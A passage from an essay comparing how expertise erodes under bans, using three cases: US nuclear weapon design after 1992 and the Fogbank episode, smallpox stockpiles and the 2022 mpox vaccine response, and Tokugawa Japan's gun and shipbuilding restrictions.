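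Few of those teachers can have learned through explosive tests. Someone who joined a laboratory at twenty-seven and completed ten years of training when testing stopped in 1992 would be seventy-one in 2026. Someone who joined at the same age in 1992 would be sixty-one and would have seen few tests, if any.

The ban on testing has become less secure. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump announced that American testing would resume. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the planned tests would check parts of weapons without causing a nuclear explosion. President Putin nevertheless told his ministries to submit proposals for possible test preparations.

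### Did the knowledge survive?

Stewardship appeared to work. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years into the moratorium. Many of the most experienced designers had gone, yet nobody was openly challenging the credibility of the American deterrent, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories meant to certify without testing. The paper argues that MacKenzie and Spinardi had thought about tacit knowledge too narrowly. Newcomers who learn the work also join a community with its own stories, ranks and sense of purpose. As long as that community believes its work matters and can find recruits, it can survive a change in its methods.

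Morale was low. People at Los Alamos joked to the anthropologist that they were dinosaurs and relics. The senior engineer, whose office was covered in souvenirs from twenty years of tests, found it hard to attract new staff and asked how anyone saves a dying culture.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, has traced three generations of weapon scientists: those who invented the bomb, those who refined it by testing and those who came after testing. In *Designed for death*, he told Caldicott that life at the laboratory before 1992 had revolved around tests, and that designers lived to make old designs smaller, lighter and more powerful. So the last generation to test was already working mostly on refinements. Later recruits have worked without the thrill and discipline of testing, but maintaining proven weapons may not require all the skill that inventing them did.

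Both accounts are better evidence of morale and confidence than of competence, and after 1992 confidence and competence were hard to tell apart. MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted that designers would trust their simulations more once no test could prove them wrong, and that computer graphics would strengthen that trust. One would therefore expect a laboratory to be confident whether or not its judgement had decayed. The full argument for uninvention also remains untested, because its main condition has never been met in the United States, where design work never stopped altogether and older designers went on teaching younger ones. The laboratories did, for a time, lose the ability to make one of their own materials.

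### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the weapons, decided to make more of it to refurbish the warheads and keep them in service for decades longer. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or moved on. The production buildings had shut in the 1990s, and workers had since dismantled all but a small pilot plant.

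The agency understood the danger and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. All three precautions went wrong:

- The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility built at the site in thirty years, and the agency and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied.
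- The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003 when other warheads took priority. It got some funding back in 2004 but did less work than planned.
- The agency dropped the substitute in 2000. It was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, and the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests behind it.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice while they had nothing to assemble. The agency's review of an earlier refurbishment had listed "we did it before so we can do it again"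 among assumptions that are often wrong.

Not everyone accepts that lost knowledge explains what happened. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, an agency spokesman said the department had kept its crucial skills, though retaining and training scientists was a continuing concern. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the GAO audit as proof only of terrible management. It has a good case, because GAO itself observes that the delay in opening the plant corresponded almost exactly to the delay in the whole programme. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *W76 Life Extension Project* (2006) had also warned that the agency was cutting planned work and postponing tests well before the bad batches appeared.

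But even better managers would have needed those two years for relearning what had been forgotten, and poor management used them up. The same could easily happen after a long ban, since the people leading the rebuilding would probably be as new to the work as everyone else.

Staff rebuilt the Fogbank process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos account reported in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, but still produced bad batches when they followed it. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, explains that modern cleaning methods were purifying one of the ingredients and so removing the source of an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered. Once the new team identified it, they could control the material's quality better than their predecessors had.

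If that account is right, the original Fogbank process depended partly on impurities in its supplies, and nobody ever knew that they mattered. Even perfect records and interviews with every retired worker would have missed this. Only continued production would have exposed the problem early, because the next batch would have failed when someone changed the cleaning method.

The recovery is also somewhat reassuring. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that supporters of new warheads had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to build them, when the agency only needed to give the old material some priority. Eight years after the decision to restart, a refurbished warhead was ready and engineers understood its ingredients better than before. But they had advantages that a society emerging from a long ban would lack. The pilot plant had survived, related sciences were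 still strong, and existing warheads stayed in service during the delay.

Good records still help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff use production files from Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made thousands of plutonium warhead cores and documented every process in detail. These staff already work with plutonium and can tell which details matter.

### Losing the knowledge on purpose

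Ritchie's view is that disarmers should welcome the erosion of tacit knowledge. Anyone who shares it would see the laboratories' efforts to prevent that erosion as part of the problem. Ritchie points out that staying a nuclear power takes constant work. Governments must pay for programmes, modernise factories, rewrite manuals, recruit and train staff, and keep politicians interested. A state that wanted its disarmament to last would have to dismantle its warheads and also stop this work, letting the whole arrangement fall apart, including the expertise.

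Ritchie starts from an earlier scale of nuclear disarmament, which runs from dismantling the explosive devices while keeping their components to abandoning every means of production. He would extend the scale to civil nuclear fuel plants and power reactors, since a country that has them can rearm more easily. He does not claim that disarmament requires closing them, which would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with the use of nuclear power to replace fossil fuels. The extended scale continues with limits on other major weapons and ends with a weakening of the belief that security depends on military strength.

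Ritchie treats total irreversibility as an ideal to work towards, since a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons. The practical aim is adequate irreversibility, which makes rearming harder and less attractive. This depends on intent as well as capacity, because a country might keep the knowledge for a long time and never use it if its people had come to think of the bomb as obsolete or shameful.

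Preserving weapon-design skills can also preserve belief in the weapons, which is a strong reason for not retaining the experts. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* argues that the laboratories sustain both the skills and a view of the world in which nuclear weapons, and therefore the laboratories, remain essential to national security. On that evidence, a reserve of weapon designers would be hard to keep neutral, and a ban that funded one would be funding its own opposition. The reserve would go on recruiting people who believed in the work, and it would supply every later government with respected experts to explain why the weapons might be needed.

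Some designers have reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss the future, and several feared that colleagues would certify weapons on very little data to please Washington. One suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent in the record. These designers evidently thought that half-preserved expertise could be worse than none, because weapon designers would keep their authority after losing their judgement.

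The main drawback of deliberate forgetting is that a later generation might have good reason to want the knowledge back. A few people want to keep nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, for instance, but most of the argument concerns other states.

### A race to rebuild

Schelling objected that disarmed powers would watch one another nervously and prepare to rearm first. Forgetting how to build the weapons is supposed to calm this race by slowing everyone down. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which can steady an unstable system. If rebuilding took years and required a large organisation, other countries would probably notice before it succeeded, provided that borders were open and intelligence agencies were good. Dennis also values the delay because it gives governments time to think and act.

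Countries would lose weapons skills at different rates, which makes forgetting a weaker safeguard. A country with a large nuclear power industry and advanced conventional weapons would keep much more of the relevant skill than one without them. Suppose the first could rebuild in three years and the second in six. Even if the second began the same day, it would face a nuclear-armed rival for three years without nuclear weapons of its own. If both had kept their designers in practice and could rebuild in three and six months, the gap would be three months. Slower rebuilding gives outsiders more opportunity to stop the first country, but if they fail, the imbalance lasts much longer.

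Governments would also find it hard to compare their own design skill with a rival's, because inspectors can count warheads and visit factories but cannot measure how much judgement remains in the rival's older engineers. Dennis notes that President Roosevelt first approved the Manhattan Project in October 1941, at roughly the time Germany decided against an equivalent effort. The Americans believed they were racing the Germans, when "only one party was actually running". A disarmed government could similarly start rebuilding its weapons to keep up with a rival that had forgotten nearly everything about making them.

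The race would spread beyond two countries. The bombing of Hiroshima turned the Soviet Union's modest research into an all-out national effort, and Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade France that the bomb was within its reach. The first country to rebuild would show every other former nuclear power that the lost skill could be recovered, and give them a reason to do so.

These differences in rebuilding time would be harmless for as long as an enforcer reliably stopped the first attempt to rebuild. If the enforcer failed after eighty years, they would matter immediately, because countries would start from the unequal positions their civilian industries had left them in, and none would know how far ahead the others were.

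## Smallpox after eradication: the kept virus, the lapsed vaccine and mpox

No emergency has yet tested what remains of the weapon-design skills that the American laboratories tried to preserve, but one has tested the precautions that governments kept after smallpox ended. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. In 2022 mpox, a milder disease caused by a related virus, spread around the world, and governments turned to the vaccines they had kept in case smallpox came back.

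Smallpox eradication differs from a ban in that it removed a disease rather than a human activity. People stopped vaccinating against smallpox because they no longer had a reason to, and they remained free to study related viruses and make other vaccines. The relevant knowledge should therefore survive better after eradication than under a reliable ban.

### What stopped

Routine smallpox vaccination ended because it had become more dangerous than the disease. The traditional vaccine contains vaccinia, a live virus related to smallpox that multiplies in the body and occasionally causes serious illness. Some armies kept vaccinating in case an enemy used smallpox as a weapon, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States also tried to resume vaccinating health workers, but reached only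 about 40,000 before side effects halted the effort. To keep a population immune, rather than just store vaccine, a government must vaccinate new people every year and accept that some will be harmed.

Manufacturers lost their market. *Current status of smallpox vaccine* (LeDuc and Becher, 1999) reported that a WHO review had found only about 60 million doses left in the world and little production. Clinical experience is also running out, since a doctor who treated smallpox in a first job in 1977 would now be in their seventies. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) lists the ability to detect and confirm cases among the requirements for readiness. Some knowledge was never gained, because eradication came before most of modern molecular biology. John Connor told the National Academies committee that scientists still do not understand much of how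 the virus interacts with its human host.

### What WHO kept

WHO planned its reserve with unusual care. It decided to keep a register of rumoured cases and investigate each one, hold vaccine under its own control, monitor the laboratories that still had the virus, and document the whole eradication campaign. It also decided to fund research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, mpox and vaccinia, partly so that some people would remain expert in them.

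The vaccine reserve was meant to be enough for 200 million people in case of unforeseen circumstances. In 1986 a committee concluded that an unforeseen emergency was too unlikely to justify a large reserve, and WHO gradually let it fall to about 2.5 million doses. The committee was right about smallpox, which has not returned, but it is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the chance of an unforeseen emergency.

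Fear of bioterrorism later reversed the policy. The United States found that nearly all of its 15.4 million doses, by then about twenty years old, were still potent, but officials had to replace all the liquid for dissolving them because it had developed problems. *Smallpox Research Activities* (2001) describes a trial in which the vaccine still worked at a fifth of its strength, which stretched the supply to about 75 million people. The government had ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in 2000, and it soon expanded the order to cover the whole population. By 2019, global stockpiles held an estimated 600 to 700 million doses, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

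This rebuilding succeeded, but it was an easy case because the vaccine virus had survived, companies had kept making other vaccines, and no outbreak made the work urgent.

### The argument over the last virus

By the mid-1980s all known stocks of the smallpox virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at a state research centre, VECTOR, in Siberia. WHO's members have been arguing about whether to destroy them ever since. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011), WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) and the National Academies record the main decisions:

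| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1986 | WHO's expert committee recommends destroying the stocks |
| 1990 | Experts propose destruction by the end of 1993, once scientists have sequenced the virus's DNA |
| 1996 | The Health Assembly sets a date of 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows temporary retention for research, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms that the stocks should be destroyed, but sets no date |
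| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping them for research |

Those who favour destroying the virus argue that an escape or theft could be catastrophic and that the research is not worth the risk. Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that all ten members of WHO's expert committee took this view in 1994. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore agreed, and in 2010 a group of independent experts pointed out that scientists could test drugs and vaccines on closely related viruses, according to The Morung Express.

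Campaigners have also argued that researchers keep finding reasons to continue the programme. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, People's Health Movement complained that the volume of research was not declining, even though a major review in 2011 had found the authorised work nearly finished. The anthropologist who studied Los Alamos had similarly observed that the weapons laboratories sustained the belief that their work was necessary.

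The best argument for keeping the virus is that scientists need it to develop drugs. A vaccine protects people before they fall ill or very soon after exposure, but patients who are already sick need treatment, and the National Academies maintain that related viruses cannot fully replace the smallpox virus in developing it. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in July 2018. Two months later, most of WHO's advisers still wanted live virus for work on a second drug that attacks the virus in a different way. They were split over whether diagnostic tests required live virus, and most thought that new vaccines did not, beyond studies already approved. Since smallpox vaccines are made from vaccinia, governments could have destroyed the smallpox virus and kept much of their defence against it.

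Destroying the virus would also achieve less than it once would have, because the published sequence makes it possible in principle to recreate it. Scientists sequenced the virus partly so that they could destroy it without losing the information. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* claims that this risk would never have arisen if WHO had destroyed the stocks in 1996, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. The dates look wrong, since sequencing began soon after the 1990 recommendation. But the campaigners have a point, because records can preserve a dangerous capacity after the material is gone.

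No one can be certain that the two official collections are the only ones. In 2014 workers at an American facility found sixteen forgotten vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Supporters of retention can cite the vials as evidence that a hidden stock might exist, and opponents as evidence that laboratories lose track of what they hold. Even if other stocks exist, destroying the official ones would remove the risk of an accident at either laboratory.

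The 2024 decision stands until a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* (variola is the smallpox virus). WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction. WHO's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024) records that Thailand still called for destruction in the debate before the decision. Thailand added that while the virus exists, the countries that want to keep it should pay to supply developing countries with cheap vaccines and other protection.

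An exception that was supposed to expire by 2002 has lasted more than two decades past its deadline. A temporary exemption that lets a few specialists keep working under another ban is likely to be similarly hard to end.

### Mpox arrives

Doctors first identified mpox in a person in 1970, and WHO's plans after eradication explicitly covered it. For decades it appeared only sporadically in Central and West Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has reported thousands of suspected cases a year since 2005, and the disease re-emerged in Nigeria in 2017. Specialists had been watching mpox for half a century, but they were surprised by how far and fast it spread between people in 2022.

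The end of vaccination probably contributed to the rise in mpox. Smallpox vaccine also protects against related viruses, so the number of people without that protection grew with each generation born after 1980. Gostin and colleagues make this argument in an article summarised by Medical Brief. *Major increase in human monkeypox incidence 30 years after smallpox vaccination campaigns cease in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Rimoin and colleagues, 2010) reports that yearly cases in one health zone had risen about twentyfold since the 1980s, from 0.72 to 14.42 per 10,000 people. Across the study area, people vaccinated decades earlier had about a fifth of the risk of unvaccinated people.

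If vaccination cuts a person's risk to a fifth, losing it should directly raise cases about fivefold at most, which is less than the observed increase. The rest could have come from infected people passing the virus to unprotected neighbours, closer contact with wild animals, or better detection.

In May 2022 mpox cases appeared in Britain, then in many other countries. Most patients were men who have sex with men, and the virus spread largely through sexual contact. Waning immunity helped make an outbreak this large possible, but it cannot explain why the virus stayed mainly within one group, because most other young adults were just as unprotected. A second wave, driven by new strains in Africa, led WHO to declare another international emergency in August 2024. That emergency was still in force in June 2025, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)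 Emergency Committee* (2025).

According to WHO (2025), 128 countries reported 124,753 confirmed mpox cases and 272 deaths between 2022 and 2024. This was a mild test of the reserve, because smallpox would have killed a far larger share of the people it infected.

### What had stayed in use

The people who had kept working and the tools that had stayed in use did fairly well. In 2024 the head of WHO's emergencies programme told members that in 2019 most governments had regarded orthopoxviruses as no threat, and that WHO had been under pressure to cut back or stop its work on them. He credited the surviving team of specialists and its network of laboratories with making an effective response possible. He was defending his own department, but the American experience supports him. When the outbreak began, public laboratories there already had approved test kits that scientists had developed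 to prepare for smallpox. No comparable kits existed for COVID-19 in early 2020.

Even so, testing started slowly. Doctors found the tests cumbersome to order, and the laboratories depended on one manufacturer for a key supply. Capacity rose from about 8,000 tests a week to 80,000 by July, after commercial laboratories joined.

The main tool was the vaccine MVA-BN, sold in the United States as Jynneos. The American government had paid its Danish maker, Bavarian Nordic, to develop it for people with weakened immune systems, who could not safely take the traditional vaccine in a smallpox emergency. The virus in MVA-BN does not multiply in the body. Researchers had tested the vaccine on animals infected with the mpox virus, so regulators approved it in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox.

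The United States also had enough of the older kind of vaccine for its whole population. That vaccine was suited to a smallpox attack, but it is risky for people with weak immune systems, skin conditions or heart disease, and mpox disproportionately affected people with HIV. The country had very little of the vaccine it needed for mpox.

MVA-BN worked reasonably well. *Vaccine Effectiveness of JYNNEOS against Mpox Disease in the United States* (Deputy et al., 2023) compared the medical records of people with and without mpox, and estimated that two doses cut the risk of the disease by 66 percent and one dose by 36 percent. Because the study did not assign the vaccine at random, differences in behaviour could have distorted these figures in either direction.

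### A stockpile on paper

When the first American case was reported on 18 May 2022, the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency medical reserve, had 2,400 doses of Jynneos, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). That was enough to vaccinate 1,200 people at two doses each.

The stockpile had once been thousands of times larger. The National Academies put it at 20 million doses, most of which expired. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The New York Times, reports that about 28 million doses had passed their three-year limit by 2017. Officials repeatedly chose not to replace them because they were paying for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. That was a sensible use of money if the new version was nearly ready, but in 2022 it was still awaiting approval.

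On paper the government still owned a great deal of vaccine. It had about 1.4 million doses in vials, most of them in Denmark, and enough frozen in bulk for perhaps 15 million more. Getting the vaccine to patients was another matter:

- About 372,000 of the finished doses were ready to ship, but the Department of Health and Human Services was reportedly slow to ask for them all.
- Another 786,000 finished doses had to wait because American regulators had not yet inspected the Danish plant.
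- The bulk vaccine needed thawing and bottling. The department placed its first order for this, for half a million doses, on 10 June, more than three weeks after the first case.

A department spokesperson told Lee, in *US waited to order the preparation of bulk stocks of monkeypox vaccine*, that the delay was partly because bulk vaccine loses years of shelf life once it leaves frozen storage. The country had fewer than fifty confirmed cases at the time, so caution was understandable. The problem is predictable for any reserve, because its managers spend years trying to make it last and then have to use it up quickly on incomplete evidence.

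By the time the order went in, Bavarian Nordic had booked other customers and could not do the work for months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many times are we going to make this kind of mistake?* (2022). Around the beginning of August, the government was distributing about 1.1 million doses, but an estimated 3.5 million were needed. It had ordered five million more in July, which MLO (2022) reported would bring the total supply to nearly seven million by mid-2023. Most of those additional doses were due long after American cases peaked in early August 2022.

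To stretch the vaccine supply, regulators allowed clinics on 9 August to inject the vaccine into the skin rather than beneath it, which takes a fifth of the usual dose. Cases then declined, though GAO attributes this to a combination of measures, not vaccination alone.

Management of the stockpile had also deteriorated. Its planners had prepared for an accidental or deliberate release of smallpox, but not for mpox, so managers had to consider whether giving out vaccine would leave the country exposed to smallpox. Several state and local officials complained that the two main federal health agencies kept referring their questions to each other. Government Executive (2024) reported that the stockpile's main guidance document dated from 2014 and did not reflect which agency was now in charge.

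A country can be left unprepared when its vaccine expires, even if the expiry date was known. A reserve of skilled people has no expiry date, so its managers would find it even easier to count capacity they had lost. The American stockpile suggests testing a reserve by how much it could deliver in the first month. How large the reserve should be is a separate question, and whether to pay for one at all depends on the value of keeping the option open.

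### Who went without

The United States faced obstacles besides supply. Nearly a year into the outbreak, about two-thirds of the people eligible for the vaccine had not received it. Black and Hispanic men had received too few doses relative to how often they caught the disease.

Countries where mpox had circulated for decades fared much worse. WHO acknowledged that low-income countries did not get the tests, vaccines and drugs that rich ones used to control the 2022 outbreak. According to Public Citizen's *Smallpox Vaccine Commitment Tracker* (2022), WHO's emergency reserve held roughly 30 million doses, including those that governments had only promised, but most were the oldest type of vaccine. The United States had pledged 20 million of them, which meant that much of the world was relying on the same US stockpile that had run short domestically.

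Donating vaccine was slow too. Japan said it had struggled to send doses abroad in time because there was too little data on how well its vaccine worked against mpox. WHO prequalified MVA-BN, an approval that helps United Nations agencies buy a vaccine, only in September 2024, more than two years after mpox had spread to Europe and America.

Price then became the obstacle. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the continent might need up to 6.4 million doses. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had agreed to buy one million doses at up to $65 each but could not afford the last 350,000, according to Public Citizen's *Mpox Vaccine Manufacturer's Excessive Price, Trump Administration Cuts Compromise Access*.

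## Guns and ocean-going ships in Tokugawa Japan

Weapon designers and smallpox doctors have been out of practice for a few decades at most, and some are still alive to teach. Japan restricted guns, large ships and foreign travel for more than two centuries, long enough that nobody alive could remember the country without the restrictions. They lasted until 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports.

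The Tokugawa shogunate imposed the restrictions. This military government ruled from Edo, now Tokyo, between 1603 and 1868. Its founder had won a civil war, and many of the defeated regional lords still had land, soldiers and profitable foreign trade. The shoguns were willing to have weapons themselves, but mainly wanted to stop these lords from rearming and restarting the war.

### The restrictions

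Japanese smiths had been copying Portuguese matchlock guns since the 1540s, and by the 1590s about three soldiers in ten carried one. In 1607 the shogunate made the town of Nagahama its only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, though smiths in the port of Sakai went on working. Nagahama's gunsmiths could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without telling the shogunate. When orders fell and some of them left, officials began paying the rest a salary whether or not they made guns, to keep them from looking for unauthorised customers. Governments paid former Soviet nuclear scientists after 1994 for much the same reason. Production still shrank. Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, but estimates of their output around 1700 range from about five hundred a year to fewer than fifty.

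The limit on ships is less certain. Vaporis (2012), in *Regulating Foreign Relations*, dates it to 1605 and puts it at 500 koku of cargo, or about 75 tonnes. According to Samurai Archives' *Buke Shohatto*, the 1635 code for warrior houses contains the same figure. But the Association for Asian Studies' *Japanese Wooden Boatbuilding History and Traditions* says there were no actual restrictions on shipbuilding. The most likely explanation is that the limit applied mainly to the lords' warships, as a Nippon Foundation museum guide describes it. People commonly called the period's coastal freighters "thousand-koku ships", which is twice the supposed maximum.

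The rules on travel were much harsher. Under an edict of 1635 that Vaporis translates, no Japanese ship could leave for a foreign country, and officials had to execute anyone who went abroad secretly or came home after living abroad. A sailor who had learned ocean navigation overseas therefore could not return to teach it. Japanese merchants, who had made about 350 licensed voyages to Southeast Asia, now had to stop. In 1639 the shogunate expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it regarded as a political threat, and ordered officials to destroy any Portuguese ship that came back and behead everyone aboard.

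The shogunate also required each lord to spend regular periods in Edo and to leave his wife and heir there permanently as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns entering the city and hostages leaving it. Enforcement was still unreliable. Many lords obeyed the shogunate's orders mostly for show, and in 1675 it had to repeat a gun-licensing order from 1661.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

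Many English-speaking readers know this history from *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese abandoned firearms after 1637 and went back to the sword, partly because the warrior class despised a weapon that made killing require so little skill. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin recommends the experiment as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

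Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's account. Enomoto reports in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) that specialists in Japan have dismissed it since the 1980s as unsupported by the archives, which record many guns. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than a thousand guns, while warriors had only two hundred.

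Estimates put the number of firearms in circulation across Japan at between 150,000 and 200,000. The American historian David Howell, who studied the villages around Edo, explains that these guns caused so little trouble because villagers thought of them as farm tools for most of the period. Villagers used them to frighten or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops, not in quarrels with one another. This began to change only in the 1840s, when fear of masterless samurai and other drifters led people to treat guns as weapons again.

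Enomoto describes the restraint as partly a bargain in which lords and peasants informally agreed not to shoot at each other. Protesters who brought guns fired them only as signals. Villages decided who could be trusted with a licence. Villagers also had plenty to fear, since an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Some owners hid unregistered guns, but most of these were for protecting crops, whereas the German army under the Treaty of Versailles hid its activities to preserve a forbidden military skill.

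The warriors kept shooting too. They turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools, which had produced more than two hundred instructional scrolls by the end of the period. Perrin was right that gun-making shrank and the weapons stopped improving. Flintlocks, which are easier to use than matchlocks, had reached Japan by 1643 but remained curiosities. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes a more modest explanation than Perrin's, that once the lords could not get guns, the shogunate had no need to make them.

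### What did lapse

Japan therefore kept its individual skill with small arms but lost much of its ability to use guns in an organised army. After the shogunate crushed a large peasant rebellion in 1638, no Japanese army fought a serious campaign for more than two centuries. Shoguns sometimes held enormous hunts that doubled as manoeuvres, including one with twenty thousand men in 1606, but these became rare. By 1800 Japan had many good shots but no officer who had directed artillery in battle or kept an army supplied in the field.

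The loss was selective at sea, too. Coastal trade flourished because Japan is mountainous and the shogunate discouraged large bridges and wheeled transport. Shipwrights kept refining their tools and designs, and taught them through six-year apprenticeships with almost nothing in writing. The Association for Asian Studies notes that by 2001 Japan's wooden boatbuilders were sixty-nine years old on average and most had never trained an apprentice. Their craft had survived two centuries of Tokugawa rule because people still needed coastal boats, and it nearly disappeared within a few decades once they no longer did. Under the shogunate, nobody had a comparable reason to keep building ocean-going ships or navigating them out of sight of land, and both skills lapsed.

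Japan had never possessed some of the technology it lacked in 1853. Steam engines and the newer kinds of artillery came from European countries that had gone on fighting and trading while Japan was at peace. Constant practice would not necessarily have closed the gap, since Qing China fought several large wars in the eighteenth century and still lost to Britain in 1842. A Japan that had kept all its seventeenth-century skills would probably have been outgunned as well, so Perry's success is weaker evidence than it may appear that losing those skills left Japan vulnerable.

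### The Dutch post at Nagasaki

Japan was less isolated than the phrase "closed country" suggests. Trade with China and Korea grew after the Portuguese left, and the shogunate let the Dutch, who had no interest in converting anyone, stay. From 1641 it confined them to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The interpreters who dealt with them had to swear a blood oath of secrecy (de Groot, 2005).

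Foreign books still entered Japan, especially after the shogunate relaxed its ban on them in 1720. Scholars used them to develop a field called *rangaku*, or Dutch learning. The National Diet Library's *Activities of Dutch Studies* shows that they concentrated on medicine, astronomy, botany and other sciences. The scholar Otsuki Gentaku opened the first Dutch school in Edo and taught many pupils, according to the library's *Tracing the History*.

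Dutch learning became a military reserve, although nobody had designed it as one. Officials grew anxious about defence after Russians attacked in the north in 1807 and a British warship, the *Phaeton*, intruded into Nagasaki in 1808. They already had people who could read technical Dutch. The National Diet Library's *Acceptance of Western Military Science at the End of Edo Period* lists translations of Dutch manuals on coastal batteries, fortification and tactics. Six translators finished one on naval gunnery in 1843.

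The Dutch also sent warnings. From 1840 they reported in detail on Britain's war with China. In 1844 their king advised the shogunate to open the country, and in 1852 the head of the Dejima post told officials that an American envoy was on the way. A reserve of scholars could tell the government what was coming but could not make it act. National Diet Library's *Opening of Japan and Japan-Netherlands Relations* records that the shogunate turned down the king's advice and made no special preparations for the Americans.

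### Learning from a book

Some of the lords moved faster. By 1836 the Nabeshima family was running a cannon foundry at Takeo, in western Japan, that probably made Western-style guns, according to Takeo City's *Cannon Casting in Takeo*. In 1841 Takashima Shuhan, a Nagasaki official, demonstrated Western gunnery near Edo and greatly impressed the lords and officials who watched. His methods then spread around the country.

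Making iron guns was much harder than firing them. In 1850 the Saga domain, which helped to guard Nagasaki, built Japan's first reverberatory furnace, which melts metal with hot gases and keeps it apart from the fuel. The furnace was based on a book by a Dutch officer, Huguenin, about the gun foundry at Liège, according to KAKEN's *2005 Fiscal Year Final Research Report Summary*. At first the iron would not melt properly. Saga had recruited swordsmiths and metal casters regardless of social rank, and they produced a cannon after many attempts, according to Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace*.

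Other domains had less success. According to IDE-JETRO's *Iron and Steel*, the builders of these furnaces had only a Dutch book to guide them. The lords of Hagi finished a furnace in 1856, but it never made usable iron, and the expense forced them to close it. MLIT, Japan's transport and infrastructure ministry, attributes Saga's greater success to better information and materials. Saga had complete translations, its own coal, and good iron that its people secretly salvaged from the ballast of foreign ships, while Hagi had incomplete information and relied on charcoal and local pig iron. A third furnace, at Nirayama, produced at least three iron cannon, but *Nirayama Reverberatory furnace and its Cannon Casting* (2006) concludes that the casting went poorly because the founders could not get iron with enough silicon.

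So written knowledge was enough for a determined domain that had the right supplies and skilled metalworkers from permitted trades. Swordsmiths had never made a large iron gun, but they knew a great deal about hot iron that they could not have learned in a year or two from a translation of Huguenin.

### Seven years to cross the Pacific

When Perry arrived in July 1853, the shogunate asked for a year's delay. It ordered new batteries for Edo Bay, and Saga built a second furnace to make fifty guns for the shogunate, according to Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain*. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships in the ninth lunar month, about three months after Perry arrived, according to Sakamoto's *幕末期芸州浅野家の軍備増強*, a study of one domain's rearmament. It also ordered a warship from the Netherlands. None of this was ready when Perry returned early in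 1854, and Japan signed a treaty.

That first treaty opened two ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, to American ships. The commercial treaties of 1858 went much further, placing foreigners in Japan under their own consuls' courts and taking away Japan's right to set its own import duties, which it did not fully recover until 1911. Japan was rebuilding throughout, but the negotiations ended long before it finished.

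The navy had to start with training. The Dutch steamer *Soembing* reached Nagasaki in August 1854, and her captain spent three months teaching gunnery, navigation, shipbuilding and steam engineering. According to Marinemuseum's *Nederlands marineonderwijs in Japan* (2020), the Dutch gave Japan the ship on 5 October 1855 and left 22 men to run a naval school. They taught in Dutch, which Japanese scholars had been studying since the previous century, according to the Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands' *The history of the Kanrin Maru shipwreck*. This knowledge of Dutch was one of Dejima's most useful legacies, because teaching could begin without anyone first having to learn a European language.

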